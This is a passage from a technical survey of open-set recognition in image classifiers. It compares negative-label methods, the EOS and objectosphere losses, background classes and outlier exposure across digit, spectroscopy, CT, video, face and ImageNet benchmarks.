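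where *s* is the cosine of the angle between the image and text vectors. The factor of 100 makes small differences in similarity decisive. Ansari and colleagues show a photograph of a daisy whose similarity is 0.319 to "daisy", a known class, but 0.348 to "blue-eyed african daisy" and 0.342 to "african daisy", both of which had ended up among the negative words. With only these three labels, the score would be 0.03, so the system would reject the daisy. Place names cause similar errors, as when a beach matches "costa rica" better than "beach".

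NegRefine uses a language model to find and delete negative words that are proper nouns or subcategories of a known class. It also handles pictures that show two things. A photograph of a bee on a flower matched "tickseed sunflower" better than "bee", but it matched "bee and tickseed sunflower" better still, which NegRefine counts as evidence for "bee".

The table shows false positive rates with ImageNet as the known classes, at a threshold that accepts 95% of known images. NINCO is a collection whose creators checked that it contains no ImageNet classes.

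| Method | iNaturalist | OpenImage-O | NINCO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Known class names only (MCM) | 32.2% | 41.0% | 79.3% |
| NegLabel | 1.9% | 28.6% | 68.7% |
| NegRefine | 1.5% | 23.9% | 62.0% |

Negative words almost solved the problem for iNaturalist's wildlife photographs, but the best method still accepted most of NINCO.

*Debiased Negative Mining Improves Out-of-distribution Detection with Pre-trained Vision-Language Models* (2026) presents a way to correct for badly chosen words without identifying them. Peng, Lu and colleagues assume that half the words in the database are too close to known classes, estimate how strongly such words would match the image, and subtract that amount from the negative side of the score. The average FPR over four datasets was 43.9% with known class names only, 25.4% with NegLabel and 22.4% with the correction. Three of the four datasets, including Places,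 contain many pictures of ImageNet classes, so some of the acceptances counted as false were probably correct.

Other methods learn the negative text. According to *ClusterMine* (2025), they train a "negative" prompt to capture what it means for an image not to belong to a class. In Peng and colleagues' comparison, the best method with learned prompts had an average FPR of 23.0%, about the same as their own method, which needs no training. For object detection, *NegAS* (2026) has a language model propose negative labels and discards those too similar to a known class.

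NegLabel's performance depends heavily on the source of its negative words. When Peng and colleagues replaced WordNet with a list of common English words, its FPR on iNaturalist rose from 1.9% to 65.4%, probably because such a list includes few plant and animal species. Its average FPR over the four datasets rose to 48.1%, which is worse than using no negative words.

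## Results on digits, small photographs and applied data

Dhamija and colleagues ran the first tests of the EOS and objectosphere losses in 2018, on handwritten digits and small photographs. Other groups have since tested the losses on more photographs, chemical spectra, CT scans, videos and faces. The losses cut false acceptances about a hundredfold on digits. The gains are smaller on photographs, where an ordinary background class often achieves most of them.

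### Digits against other characters

In the first experiment, the known classes were the ten MNIST digits and the negatives were handwritten Latin letters. Dhamija and colleagues trained one LeNet++ network with plain softmax on the digits alone, and others on digits and letters with a background class, the EOS loss or the objectosphere loss. They tested each network on 10,032 Devanagari characters, 10,000 CIFAR-10 photographs and 18,724 images from NotMNIST, which contains the letters A to J in many typefaces. The table gives the CCR at fixed false positive rates. A zero means no threshold accepted any digits at that rate.

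| Inputs to reject | FPR | Softmax | Background class | EOS | Objectosphere |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Devanagari | 0.01% | 0 | 0 | 0.714 | 0.735 |
| Devanagari | 0.1% | 0 | 0.440 | 0.875 | 0.911 |
| Devanagari | 1% | 0.078 | 0.753 | 0.958 | 0.966 |
| Devanagari | 10% | 0.901 | 0.931 | 0.979 | 0.979 |
| NotMNIST | 0.01% | 0 | 0.381 | 0.420 | 0.512 |
| NotMNIST | 1% | 0.495 | 0.907 | 0.952 | 0.956 |
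| CIFAR-10 | 0.01% | 0.768 | 0.823 | 0.973 | 0.966 |
| CIFAR-10 | 10% | 0.964 | 0.973 | 0.981 | 0.979 |

To accept and correctly name about 90% of the digits, a softmax network must also accept 10% of the Devanagari characters, or about 1,000 of them. A network trained with the objectosphere loss accepts 0.1%, or about ten. With the EOS loss, the network accepts slightly more than 0.1%, and with a background class, between 1% and 10%. When the unknown inputs are photographs, softmax reaches a CCR of 0.964 while accepting 1,000 of them, and the objectosphere network reaches 0.966 while accepting one.

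Training on letters accounts for most of this improvement. At an FPR of 1% on Devanagari, the background class raised the CCR from 0.078 to 0.753, equal targets raised it to 0.958, and the length penalty added only 0.008. The ranking of the EOS and objectosphere losses also depends on the random starting weights, and the table gives no measure of spread. The results at 0.01% are especially fragile because they depend on the one or two unknown images with the highest scores.

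The training data included handwritten letters A to J, but no Devanagari characters or photographs. NotMNIST therefore tests whether a network that learned to reject handwritten letters also rejects printed ones. At the strictest setting, the EOS and objectosphere networks had a lower CCR on these familiar letters than on Devanagari.

A practical digit classifier would probably improve by less than the hundredfold reduction. That result came from LeNet++, which uses two-dimensional features, and Bösch's results on unknown letters were much weaker.

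### Small photographs

In the second experiment, Dhamija and colleagues trained ResNet-18 with the ten CIFAR-10 classes as known classes and half of the CIFAR-100 class groups as negatives. The unknown inputs, from classes absent from training, were 4,500 images from the other half of CIFAR-100 and 26,032 house numbers from SVHN. The last column shows the objectosphere network's softmax score multiplied by the feature length.

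| Inputs to reject | FPR | Softmax | Background class | EOS | Objectosphere | Scaled objectosphere |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100 | 0.1% | 0.071 | 0.160 | 0.178 | 0.187 | 0.258 |
| CIFAR-100 | 1% | 0.234 | 0.343 | 0.350 | 0.360 | 0.433 |
| CIFAR-100 | 10% | 0.514 | 0.605 | 0.586 | 0.635 | 0.665 |
| House numbers | 0.01% | 0.192 | 0.201 | 0.107 | 0.186 | 0.255 |
| House numbers | 0.1% | 0.295 | 0.302 | 0.234 | 0.339 | 0.390 |
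| House numbers | 1% | 0.460 | 0.480 | 0.428 | 0.507 | 0.545 |
| House numbers | 10% | 0.647 | 0.698 | 0.621 | 0.689 | 0.701 |

At an FPR of 1% on CIFAR-100, the scaled score raised the CCR from 0.234 to 0.433, but the classifier still rejected or mislabelled more than half of the known photographs. At a CCR of 0.514, softmax accepts 450 of the 4,500 unknown images, while the scaled score accepts about 100, based on interpolation between the table's entries. This reduction is roughly fivefold, compared with a hundredfold on digits. CIFAR-100 includes wolves, buses and pickup trucks, which resemble the dogs, cars and trucks of CIFAR-10 much more closely than most Devanagari characters resemble digits.

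A little over half of the gain at 1% came from adding a background class. Switching to the EOS loss and then adding the length penalty each contributed less than 0.01, and scaling by feature length contributed 0.074. Dhamija and colleagues list scaled results only for the objectosphere network, so the table does not show whether scaling would also have helped the softmax and background-class networks.

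On house numbers, the EOS loss did worse than plain softmax at every listed false positive rate, and the unscaled objectosphere loss did worse than both softmax and the background class at 0.01%. The background class beat both new losses at very low false positive rates only on house numbers, although Dhamija and colleagues drew that conclusion for ResNet-18 as a whole. On CIFAR-100 at 0.1%, the background class did worse than both losses.

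The CIFAR-100 negatives may have been too narrow, since nearly the same loss worked well on house numbers when Bitterwolf and colleagues used a broad collection of photographs instead.

Van den Bergh and colleagues ran a similar test in 2026 and repeated it over five random trials. They used four CIFAR-10 classes as known, 50 CIFAR-100 classes as negatives and 50 others as unknown. The test uses outlier exposure in place of the nearly identical EOS loss. The table gives the average CCR, with standard deviations in brackets, using the largest softmax score as the rejection score.

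| Training | FPR 0.1% | FPR 1% | FPR 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax, no negatives | 0.319 (0.037) | 0.542 (0.039) | 0.794 (0.016) |
| Background class | 0.654 (0.044) | 0.838 (0.029) | 0.938 (0.009) |
| Outlier exposure | 0.667 (0.076) | 0.835 (0.034) | 0.940 (0.011) |
| Objectosphere | 0.702 (0.082) | 0.851 (0.025) | 0.940 (0.011) |

All three methods that train on negatives correctly accepted more known images at an FPR of 1% than softmax did at 10%. The differences between the three are smaller than the variation between trials, so this test gives no clear reason to prefer either new loss to a background class.

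The gains are larger than in 2018, probably because the task was easier. Van den Bergh and colleagues point to the limited variety among the known classes and the large gap between them and the unknown ones. The number of negative classes also mattered. With ten negative and ten unknown classes, the CCR at an FPR of 1% was 0.638 for softmax and 0.807 for the background class. With 50 of each, softmax fell to 0.542 while the background class rose to 0.838.

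### One digit pays for the others

These averages can hide a large loss in a single class. Van den Bergh and colleagues also trained on digits with the letters A to M as negatives and N to Z as unknowns. They deliberately kept "i" and "l", which look like a 1, and "g", which can look like a 9. The table gives the CCR for individual digits at a threshold chosen on validation data. Each range covers five rejection scores.

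| Training | Digit 1 | Digit 9 | Other digits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax, no negatives | 0.941–0.976 | 0.895–0.919 | 0.867–0.979 |
| Background class | 0.670–0.948 | 0.924–0.956 | 0.952–0.995 |
| Outlier exposure | 0.657–0.866 | 0.942–0.972 | 0.967–0.998 |
| Objectosphere | 0.581–0.887 | 0.936–0.953 | 0.977–0.996 |

Training on letters improved results for most digits but made the network reject or misread many more 1s. Van den Bergh and colleagues attribute this to shortened features and recommend the background class, which avoids them. With the background class, the CCR for the digit 1 was 0.948 under the most favourable rejection score but 0.670 under the least favourable, so avoiding short features did not fully solve the problem.

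### Spectra of chemicals and bacteria

The most favourable applied result comes from Raman spectroscopy, which identifies a substance by how it scatters laser light. In *Raman spectroscopy in open world learning settings using the Objectosphere approach*, Balytskyi, Bendesky and colleagues (2021) used 20 amino acids as known classes. They randomly split 20 other chemicals into ten negative and ten unknown classes, so the unknown chemicals did not appear in training.

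With plain softmax and a threshold of 0.99, the network accepted 10.0% of the unknown spectra and rejected 7.0% of the known ones. With the EOS loss and a threshold of 0.93, it accepted no unknown spectra and rejected 2.37% of the known ones. With the objectosphere loss and a threshold of 0.91, it also accepted no unknown spectra and rejected only 0.26% of the known ones. With both losses, the network labeled all the accepted amino acids correctly.

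The task was unusually clean because each spectrum came from one point on a small map of a pure crystalline sample. The researchers used five-sixths of the spectra for training and the rest for testing. If the training and test spectra of an amino acid came from the same map, as the description suggests, the network never had to recognise a new sample of it. The experiment is therefore better evidence of how well a system rejects new chemicals than of how many known ones it would fail to recognise in practice.

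Bacteria proved much harder. In *Enhancing Open-World Bacterial Raman Spectra Identification by Feature Regularization*, Balytskyi, Kalashnyk and colleagues (2023) used noisy spectra from 30 classes of pathogen. They kept ten classes, including drug-resistant *Staphylococcus*, out of training to serve as unknowns. They then raised the threshold for each known class until the system made no false acceptances or labelling errors, and counted the known spectra it still accepted.

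With 15 known classes, plain softmax accepted 45.1% of the known spectra under this rule. Networks trained with five more classes as negatives accepted 55.5% with the EOS loss and 55.4% with the objectosphere loss. Finding these thresholds requires the unknown spectra, so these are the best results in hindsight. With one threshold for all classes, no network accepted more than about 18% of the known spectra without an error.

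The choice of negatives mattered as much as the choice of loss. The next table compares networks on the same ten known classes. One group of five other classes closely resembles these ten, and a second group of five resembles them less.

| Close group | Less close group | Training loss | Known spectra accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Not used | Not used | Softmax | 40.3% |
| Negative | Not used | EOS | 42.3% |
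| Known | Not used | Softmax | 46.7% |
| Not used | Negative | EOS | 46.7% |
| Not used | Negative | Objectosphere | 51.8% |
| Not used | Known | Softmax | 30.9% |
| Known | Negative | EOS | 52.1% |

Training the network to classify the close group improved the result by 6.4 percentage points, compared with only 2 for training it to reject that group. Balytskyi and colleagues explain that a network cannot easily focus on some spectra while ignoring others that look almost the same. An engineer with labelled examples of a close group may therefore do better to add them as known classes. This needs testing, because the less close group helped as negatives but made the result worse as extra known classes.

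Other medical signals may be harder still. In *A Benchmark Protocol and Fairness Analysis Towards Open-Set EEG Seizure Type Classification*, Bakhtiarvand, Boult and colleagues (2026) found that the best of seven post-processing scores reached an AUROC of only 0.66 on unknown seizure types. They did not train on negatives, so it is unclear whether these losses would help.

### Surgical markers in CT scans

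Surgeons attach small titanium markers to a patient so that a navigation system can align the patient with a scan. Regodić, Bardosi and Freysinger (2021), in *Automated fiducial marker detection and localization in volumetric computed tomography images*, trained a network to distinguish screws, spherical markers and other bright structures. The test scans were new and contained 241 screws, 151 spheres and 1,550 other structures. Converting the published percentages for screws into counts gives:

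| Training | Screws found | Other objects labelled as screws |
|---|---|---|
| Softmax, no negatives | 181 | 1,073 |
| Background class | 234 | 196 |
| EOS | 217 | 168 |
| Objectosphere | 224 | 136 |

Training on negatives removed most of the false screws. Compared with the background class, the objectosphere loss produced 60 fewer false screws but missed 10 more real ones. Each row uses a different operating point, so the table does not show which method has the better curve. Spherical markers were easy for all four methods, with false positive rates between 1.9% and 3.0%.

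The structures to reject were largely of the same kinds as the training negatives, such as segmentation errors and other dense objects. The study therefore tests how well the network rejects familiar negative classes in new scans, and does not show how it would respond to a kind of implant absent from its training data.

### Actions in video

Berti, Pasquale and Natale (2026), in *A Baseline Study and Benchmark for Few-Shot Open-Set Action Recognition*, tested systems that learn new actions from one or five videos of each. Given five such actions, the system has to match a new video to one of them or reject it. In training, videos of other actions served as negatives. None of the test actions appeared in training, including the ones the system had to name.

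Across five datasets and two kinds of network, the EOS loss increased the area under the OSCR curve in 12 of 15 comparisons. The largest gain was 0.035 and the largest drop was 0.005. A background class was far less reliable, with results ranging from a gain of 0.030 to a drop of 0.175. Berti and colleagues suspect that networks trained with a background class memorised scenery from the training videos instead of learning a general idea of an unknown action.

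Part of the difference may come from the rejection scores, which were the background score for the background class and the largest known-class score for the EOS loss. Bitterwolf and colleagues had found that the choice of score can matter more than the loss. The best method in the study was a small additional network that uses the difference between a video's features and those of the closest known action. It also trains on negatives, and beat the EOS loss in 14 of the 15 comparisons.

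### Faces on a watchlist

A watchlist system should identify a few listed people and ignore everyone else. In *Open-Set Face Recognition with Maximal Entropy and Objectosphere Loss*, Vareto, Linghu and colleagues (2023) left a large pretrained face network unchanged and trained a small adapter network on its features. They compared the losses already described with their own maximal entropy loss, which treats negatives as the EOS loss does but makes the task harder for known faces:

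$$-\log \frac{e^{l_c - m}}{e^{l_c - m} + \sum_{c' \neq c} e^{l_{c'}}}$$

The margin *m*, set to 0.4, lowers the correct person's logit during training. If that logit is 4 and the others are 1 and 0, the margin reduces that person's softmax score from 0.936 to 0.908 and raises the loss from 0.066 to 0.097, so training has to widen the gap between people further.

The researchers ran tests on three collections of face images. In LFW, a set of mostly good-quality photographs, 602 people were known, 1,070 were negative and 4,096 were unknown. UCCS contains surveillance pictures of students on a campus, and unlisted passers-by served as both negatives and unknowns. For IJB-C, which mixes photographs and video frames, the researchers took known and unknown people from two separate lists and used LFW faces as negatives. The table gives the share of known faces that the system accepted and identified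 correctly at an FPR of 1%, using features from the ArcFace network.

| Method | LFW | UCCS | IJB-C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pretrained network, no adapter | 0.995 | 0.701 | 0.772 |
| Adapter, softmax | 0.823 | 0.660 | 0.449 |
| Adapter, background class | 0.893 | 0.671 | 0.388 |
| Adapter, EOS | 0.985 | 0.713 | 0.692 |
| Adapter, objectosphere | 0.989 | 0.724 | 0.540 |
| Adapter, maximal entropy | 0.990 | 0.733 | 0.706 |

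On both LFW and IJB-C, the pretrained network did better without an adapter than with one trained using the EOS loss. The EOS adapter still did much better than one trained with softmax, especially on IJB-C. LFW had only three training pictures per person, so the adapter had little to learn from, and the losses mainly limited the damage it did to features that already worked.

On UCCS, the new losses raised the rate by 0.012 to 0.032 over the pretrained network. The gain was larger with features from an older network, VGGFace2, where the EOS loss raised the rate from 0.449 to 0.572. But even with these features, an adapter trained without negatives reached 0.547, so most of the gain came from adapting to the campus pictures.

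The system identifies a face by the angle between its features and the average features of each listed person. This comparison ignores feature length, so any separation in length produced by the objectosphere loss cannot directly affect the decision. Vareto and colleagues also chose the loss's settings on UCCS and reused them on the other collections, which may have contributed to the loss's weak result on IJB-C.

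The LFW and IJB-C results in the table are for people absent from the adapter's training. This is less certain for UCCS, where the passers-by have no identity labels, so the same person may appear in both the training and test pictures. In a further experiment on IJB-C, Vareto and colleagues replaced the LFW negatives with people from IJB-C's second list. The losses that train on negatives then outperformed the pretrained network, but the same people also served as the unknowns in the test. Vareto and colleagues concede that a real watchlist would rarely have such an overlap and present the result as a reference point for the best achievable accuracy.

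## Results on ImageNet

ImageNet photographs are larger and more varied than the pictures in the tests above, and a classifier for them may have to distinguish hundreds of classes. Palechor and colleagues used them to build three tests with separate negative and unknown classes. The EOS loss made networks far better at rejecting the negative classes they had trained on. The improvement was about half as large for unknown classes that looked nothing like the known ones, and very small for unknown classes that resembled them.

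### Three ways to divide the classes

The tests, which Palechor and colleagues call protocols, take their classes from the 1,000 in the ImageNet recognition contest. WordNet arranges these classes in a tree, so that "Norfolk terrier" sits under "hunting dog", which sits under "dog". Each protocol assigns different branches of the tree, or parts of the same branch, to the three groups.

| Protocol | Known | Negative | Unknown |
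|---|---|---|---|
| P1 | 116 dog breeds | 67 other four-legged animals | 166 non-animals, such as food, vehicles and devices |
| P2 | 30 breeds of hunting dog | 31 other breeds of hunting dog | 55 other four-legged animals |
| P3 | 151 mixed animals, plants and objects | 97 mixed animals, plants and objects | 164 mixed animals, plants and objects |

The networks train on 80% of the contest's training images for the known and negative classes, and the other 20% are used for validation. The test images, 50 per class, come from the contest's own validation set, so none of them were used in training, including those from the negative classes.

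Unknown inputs can be easier to reject in a protocol where the known classes are harder to tell apart. In P1, the network has to distinguish a Norfolk terrier from a Norwich terrier, but it can reject a banana or a fire engine because neither looks like a dog. In P3, classification is easier because many of the known classes are as different as an ostrich and a basset hound. Rejection is harder because similar dogs fall into different groups; for example, the golden retriever is known, the Labrador retriever is negative and the German short-haired pointer is unknown. P2 should fall in between, since its unknown animals share features such as fur with the known dogs.

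Accuracy on the known classes fits this design. A network with ordinary training correctly classifies 67.8% of the known test images on P1 and 77.7% on P3. On P2 its accuracy is 68.3%, with only 30 classes to choose from but a quarter as many known training images as on P1.

The order of difficulty is less clear for rejecting unknown inputs. At an FPR of 10%, the same networks keep 81% of their accuracy on P1, 64% on P2 and 70% on P3, which makes P2 the hardest. At an FPR of 1%, P3 is the hardest, because no threshold on the softmax score brings its FPR that low. The class lists may explain part of this. P2's "other four-legged animals" include eight breeds of toy dog, such as the Chihuahua. P3's unknown classes include all the turtles and lizards in the contest, so none of its known classes is a turtle or a lizard.

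### Negative classes against unknown classes

Bisgin and colleagues compared three kinds of training on each protocol: plain softmax without negatives, a background class and the EOS loss. Each network was a ResNet-50, a standard design for image classification, trained for 120 epochs (passes through the training data). The table shows the CCR when inputs are rejected if their largest known-class softmax score falls below a threshold. A dash means no threshold reached that FPR.

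| Protocol | Training | Negative, FPR 1% | Negative, FPR 10% | Unknown, FPR 1% | Unknown, FPR 10% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| P1 | Softmax | 0.191 | 0.441 | 0.319 | 0.550 |
| P1 | Background class | 0.371 | 0.619 | 0.365 | 0.547 |
| P1 | EOS | 0.605 | 0.684 | 0.408 | 0.667 |
| P2 | Softmax | 0.110 | 0.339 | 0.189 | 0.440 |
| P2 | Background class | 0.243 | 0.468 | 0.147 | 0.397 |
| P2 | EOS | 0.364 | 0.606 | 0.231 | 0.476 |
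| P3 | Softmax | – | 0.433 | – | 0.540 |
| P3 | Background class | 0.296 | 0.558 | 0.241 | 0.549 |
| P3 | EOS | 0.383 | 0.656 | 0.294 | 0.568 |

At an FPR of 10%, the EOS loss raised the CCR against negative classes by 0.22 to 0.27 on every protocol. Against unknown classes, the gain was 0.117 on P1, 0.036 on P2 and 0.028 on P3, which is about half the gain against negative classes on P1 but only about an eighth on P2 and P3. The background class clearly helped with negative classes, but it did worse than the EOS loss against unknown classes, changing the CCR at an FPR of 10% by −0.003 on P1, −0.043 on P2 and 0.009 on P3.

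Plain softmax, which was trained on neither the negative nor the unknown classes, had a higher CCR against unknown classes than against negative ones on all three protocols. Training with the EOS loss reversed that order each time. The higher CCR against negative classes under EOS must therefore come largely from having trained on them, rather than from the unknown classes simply being harder to reject.

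The next table shows the gap as the number of unknown images accepted. It compares plain softmax at an FPR of 10% with an EOS network at the same CCR. The EOS numbers are approximate because they are interpolated on a logarithmic scale between the published false positive rates.

| Protocol | Negative images accepted, softmax | Negative images accepted, EOS | Unknown images accepted, softmax | Unknown images accepted, EOS |
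|---|---|---|---|---|
| P1 | 335 | 6 | 830 | 290 |
| P2 | 155 | 12 | 275 | 195 |
| P3 | 485 | 75 | 820 | 650 |

On P1, false acceptances from negative classes fell more than fiftyfold, and those from unknown classes fell about threefold. On P3, the EOS network still accepted about four-fifths of the unknown images that the softmax network accepted. In Dhamija and colleagues' 2018 experiments, the best new method cut false acceptances of unknown classes about a hundredfold on digits and fivefold on CIFAR photographs.

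The EOS loss lowered the scores of unknown images, even on P3. Palechor and colleagues' confidence figures imply that P3's unknown images had an average top score of 0.77 after plain softmax training and 0.32 after EOS training. However, the study's histograms show that many unknown images on P2 and P3 still scored close to 1 under every kind of training. Bösch's experiment with letters had a similar outcome.

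Training on negative examples had a small effect on ordinary accuracy. With the EOS loss, accuracy rose from 67.8% to 68.4% on P1, but fell from 68.3% to 66.4% on P2 and from 77.7% to 76.3% on P3. Bisgin and colleagues attribute the drops to the heavy weight of the negative examples, which closely resemble the known ones on P2 and P3.

### How much of the gain requires training on negatives

Two simpler changes produce most of the improvement on P1's unknown classes. One is to stop ordinary training early. Palechor and colleagues propose a measure for choosing the epoch at which to stop:

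$$\gamma = \frac{1}{2}\left[\underset{\text{known } x}{\text{average}}\; S_{\text{correct}}(x) \;+\; \underset{\text{negative } x}{\text{average}} \left(1 - \max_c S_c(x) + \frac{1}{K}\right)\right]$$

The measure equals 1 when every known validation image has a score of 1 for the right class and every negative image has the same score for each class. With a background class, the term 1/*K* drops out, because the scores for the known classes can then all be zero. For plain softmax on P1, the measure peaked at epoch 20. The table shows the effect on the test with unknown classes. Its figures for the final epoch differ slightly from those of Bisgin and colleagues.

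| Training on P1 | Epoch | CCR at FPR 1% | CCR at FPR 10% | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax | 120 | 0.326 | 0.549 | 0.678 |
| Softmax | 20 | 0.543 | 0.664 | 0.667 |
| EOS | 120 | 0.409 | 0.667 | 0.684 |
| EOS | 105 | 0.535 | 0.683 | 0.694 |

A softmax network that never trained on negative examples matched the fully trained EOS network at a false positive rate of 10% and outperformed it at 1%. It lost about one percentage point of accuracy. Negative validation images were used only to choose the epoch.

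This fits the earlier finding that cross-entropy keeps raising scores long after the predicted labels are correct. The average top score on P1's unknown images rose from about 0.10 at epoch 20 to 0.54 at epoch 120. Over the same period, the average score of the correct class on known images rose only from 0.58 to 0.67.

On the harder protocols, P2 and P3, early stopping lowered the CCR of plain softmax at an FPR of 10%, from 0.443 to 0.384 on P2 and from 0.540 to 0.509 on P3. Accuracy on P3 also fell by three points, but an FPR of 1% became reachable there, with a CCR of 0.239. Palechor and colleagues advise against using their measure for plain softmax because it lowers accuracy. Bisgin and colleagues always used the final epoch, partly because no single measure suited all three kinds of training.

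The other change is to threshold the largest logit instead of the largest softmax score, which requires no negative examples. On P1, this raised the ordinary softmax network's CCR at an FPR of 10% from 0.550 to 0.656, close to the 0.667 of the EOS network with softmax scores. At an FPR of 1%, the ordinary network with logits reached 0.503, well above the EOS network's 0.408 with softmax scores. On P2, the ordinary network with logits also beat the EOS network with softmax scores, by 0.501 to 0.476.

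The EOS loss still has a clear advantage against negative classes. On P1, using the maximum logit score at an FPR of 10%, the EOS network had a CCR of 0.683, compared with 0.505 for the ordinary network. Engineers who can predict which unwanted classes will appear therefore have a good reason to train on them.

### Combining the training with other rejection rules

Bisgin and colleagues applied five rejection rules to every network: the two simple scores, OpenMax, PROSER with its placeholder outputs, and the Extreme Value Machine (EVM), which uses distances between training features to estimate how likely an input is to belong to each class. They rewrote PROSER for ResNet-50 and corrected its published code, which did not check that the two images in a mixture belonged to different classes.

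The table shows the CCR against unknown classes at an FPR of 10%. Each protocol has two columns, one for the network trained with plain softmax and one for the network trained with the EOS loss.

| Rejection rule | P1, softmax | P1, EOS | P2, softmax | P2, EOS | P3, softmax | P3, EOS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Largest softmax score | 0.550 | 0.667 | 0.440 | 0.476 | 0.540 | 0.568 |
| Maximum logit score | 0.656 | 0.673 | 0.501 | 0.497 | 0.519 | 0.558 |
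| OpenMax | 0.616 | 0.672 | 0.416 | 0.501 | 0.546 | 0.574 |
| EVM | 0.589 | 0.604 | 0.452 | 0.423 | 0.524 | 0.548 |
| PROSER | 0.585 | 0.687 | 0.474 | 0.502 | 0.518 | 0.558 |

PROSER on top of the EOS network gave the best result on P1, with a CCR of 0.687 and the highest accuracy of any combination, 70.1%. OpenMax was better at strict thresholds. It raised the CCR of the EOS network from 0.408 to 0.586 at an FPR of 1%, and from 0.170 to 0.362 at 0.1%. OpenMax on the ordinary network already reached 0.554 and 0.279 at those rates, so most of this improvement comes from OpenMax rather than from the EOS loss.

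On P3, neither combination helped much. OpenMax raised the CCR of the EOS network by 0.006 at an FPR of 10% and lowered it by 0.003 at 1%. PROSER lowered it from 0.568 to 0.558 at 10% and from 0.294 to 0.255 at 1%. On P2, the best combination with the EOS loss scored 0.001 higher than the ordinary network using the maximum logit score.

The EVM's results show a danger of relying on negative examples. On P1, at an FPR of 1%, its CCR against unknown classes was 0.307 on the ordinary network but only 0.031 on the EOS network. Bisgin and colleagues chose its settings using known and negative validation images, and they suspect that those settings transfer badly to unknown classes. They tuned OpenMax and PROSER the same way, so the results for these rules depend slightly on negative data even on ordinary networks.

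### Unequal weights and missing tests

Bisgin and colleagues conclude that the background class was inferior to the EOS loss throughout. This is true with softmax scores, but the background-class loss also gave the negative examples far less weight, and Bitterwolf and colleagues found little difference between the two designs in their controlled comparison. Palechor and colleagues suspect that their class weights were too drastic, and suggest giving the negatives more weight in the background class and less in the EOS loss. Even with these weights, the background-class network sometimes does better under other rejection rules. With PROSER on P3, it has a CCR of 0.273 at an FPR of 1%, against 0.255 for the EOS network.

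Small differences in these tables are also uncertain because neither study reports the spread over repeated runs. The two studies describe the same training for the background class, yet their CCRs against unknown classes at an FPR of 10% differ by 0.028 on P1, 0.058 on P2 and 0.006 on P3. Their figures for softmax and EOS agree almost exactly, which suggests that only the background-class networks were new in the second study. If retraining alone can shift a result by that much, the EOS gains of 0.036 on P2 and 0.028 on P3 may be partly due to chance, but the gain of 0.117 on P1 is too large to explain this way.

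All the results come from one architecture, ResNet-50. Neither study tested the objectosphere loss, so they do not show whether its length penalty would help on these protocols.

The nearest evidence comes from an older paper, *Are Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Effective on Large-Scale Datasets?* (2019). Roady, Hayes and colleagues combined the EOS loss with a penalty on feature length much like the one in the objectosphere loss. They trained one network to classify the 1,000 ImageNet classes, using Places images as negatives, and another to classify 434 kinds of scene, using ImageNet images as negatives. They compared this training with plain cross-entropy and with a separate yes-or-no output for each class, under six rejection rules.

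The benefit of special training shrank on these large datasets when the unknown classes came from the same dataset as the known ones, and no method considerably outperformed plain cross-entropy. Roady and colleagues consider negative examples useful where suitable ones exist, but impractical for a classifier with a thousand classes, because pictures that belong to none of them are hard to find. They removed the classes that ImageNet and Places share, but some of the remaining scenes probably still contained known objects. The scenes used as negatives may also have been too easy to distinguish from the known classes.

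### Outlier exposure with hundreds of classes

Outlier exposure, which is almost the same as the EOS loss, has had more large-scale tests. *OpenOOD v1.5* (Zhang, Yang and colleagues, 2023) compared about 40 methods on common datasets. Its largest test of outlier exposure used 200 of the ImageNet contest's 1,000 classes as known and the other 800 as negative. Some earlier tests had used negatives from the same classes as the test images, so the study kept these groups separate.

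The table shows the AUROC computed from softmax scores, averaged over three training runs. The "similar" unknown images come from datasets that are close to the known one or hard to distinguish from it, and the "different" ones come from datasets that are easier to reject.

| Known classes | Negatives | Similar, normal training | Similar, outlier exposure | Different, normal training | Different, outlier exposure |
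|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 597 ImageNet classes | 0.880 | 0.948 | 0.907 | 0.960 |
| CIFAR-100 | 597 ImageNet classes | 0.803 | 0.883 | 0.778 | 0.814 |
| 200 ImageNet classes | 800 ImageNet classes | 0.833 | 0.848 | 0.901 | 0.890 |

With CIFAR as the known data, outlier exposure raised the AUROC on similar unknowns by 0.07 to 0.08. With 200 ImageNet classes, it raised it by only 0.015 and did slightly worse than normal training on dissimilar unknowns. Both ImageNet differences are several times the standard deviation between runs, so they are probably real. RegMixup, which also trains on blends of known images, reached 0.841 on similar unknowns and 0.908 on dissimilar ones without any negatives.

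Zhang and colleagues conclude that negatives help mainly when the unknown test images resemble them. On CIFAR-100, for instance, some of the similar unknowns came from Tiny ImageNet, whose pictures are much like the negatives. Resemblance cannot be the whole explanation, because the 800 ImageNet classes should have been good negatives. There were four times as many of them as known classes, both came from the same collection, and one of the two sets of similar unknowns consisted of further ImageNet classes. Even a broad and closely matched set of negatives may not cover most unknown classes.

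The team did not test outlier exposure with all 1,000 classes as known. They found it hard to collect negatives that did not overlap with the test images, and they knew of no outlier exposure method that had succeeded at that scale.

Wang and colleagues did run that test. On small benchmarks, outlier exposure was the best training method they tested. With CIFAR-10 as the known classes and 300,000 random photographs as negatives, it raised the average AUROC of the maximum logit score over six other datasets from 0.944 to 0.986. They then trained ResNet-50 networks on ImageNet and on three specialised datasets, with negatives from either Places or YFCC15M, a large collection of web photographs. Each table cell gives the AUROC of the maximum logit score, first for easy unknown classes and then for hard ones.

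| Known classes | Normal training | Outlier exposure, Places | Outlier exposure, YFCC15M |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 0.803 / 0.751 | 0.824 / 0.756 | 0.794 / 0.726 |
| Bird species | 0.883 / 0.793 | 0.792 / 0.738 | 0.752 / 0.703 |
| Car models | 0.940 / 0.822 | 0.910 / 0.787 | 0.840 / 0.713 |
| Aircraft models | 0.907 / 0.826 | 0.884 / 0.792 | 0.742 / 0.666 |

Using Places as the outlier data helped a little on ImageNet, mostly with the easy unknown classes. In every other case, outlier exposure did worse than normal training, sometimes by more than 0.15. Landscapes and holiday snapshots are easy for a bird classifier to distinguish from birds, which explains why training on them didn't help, but not why the results dropped so much.

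To find the cause, Wang and colleagues measured the distance in feature space between each unknown test image and the nearest negatives. Outlier exposure worked better when this distance was smaller, on both small and large datasets. On the small benchmarks, the training images nearest to an unknown image were usually negatives, but on the large ones they often were not. Replacing the 300,000 random photographs with YFCC15M on the small benchmarks did not improve performance. The success on small datasets thus seems to depend on negatives that happen to resemble the test images.

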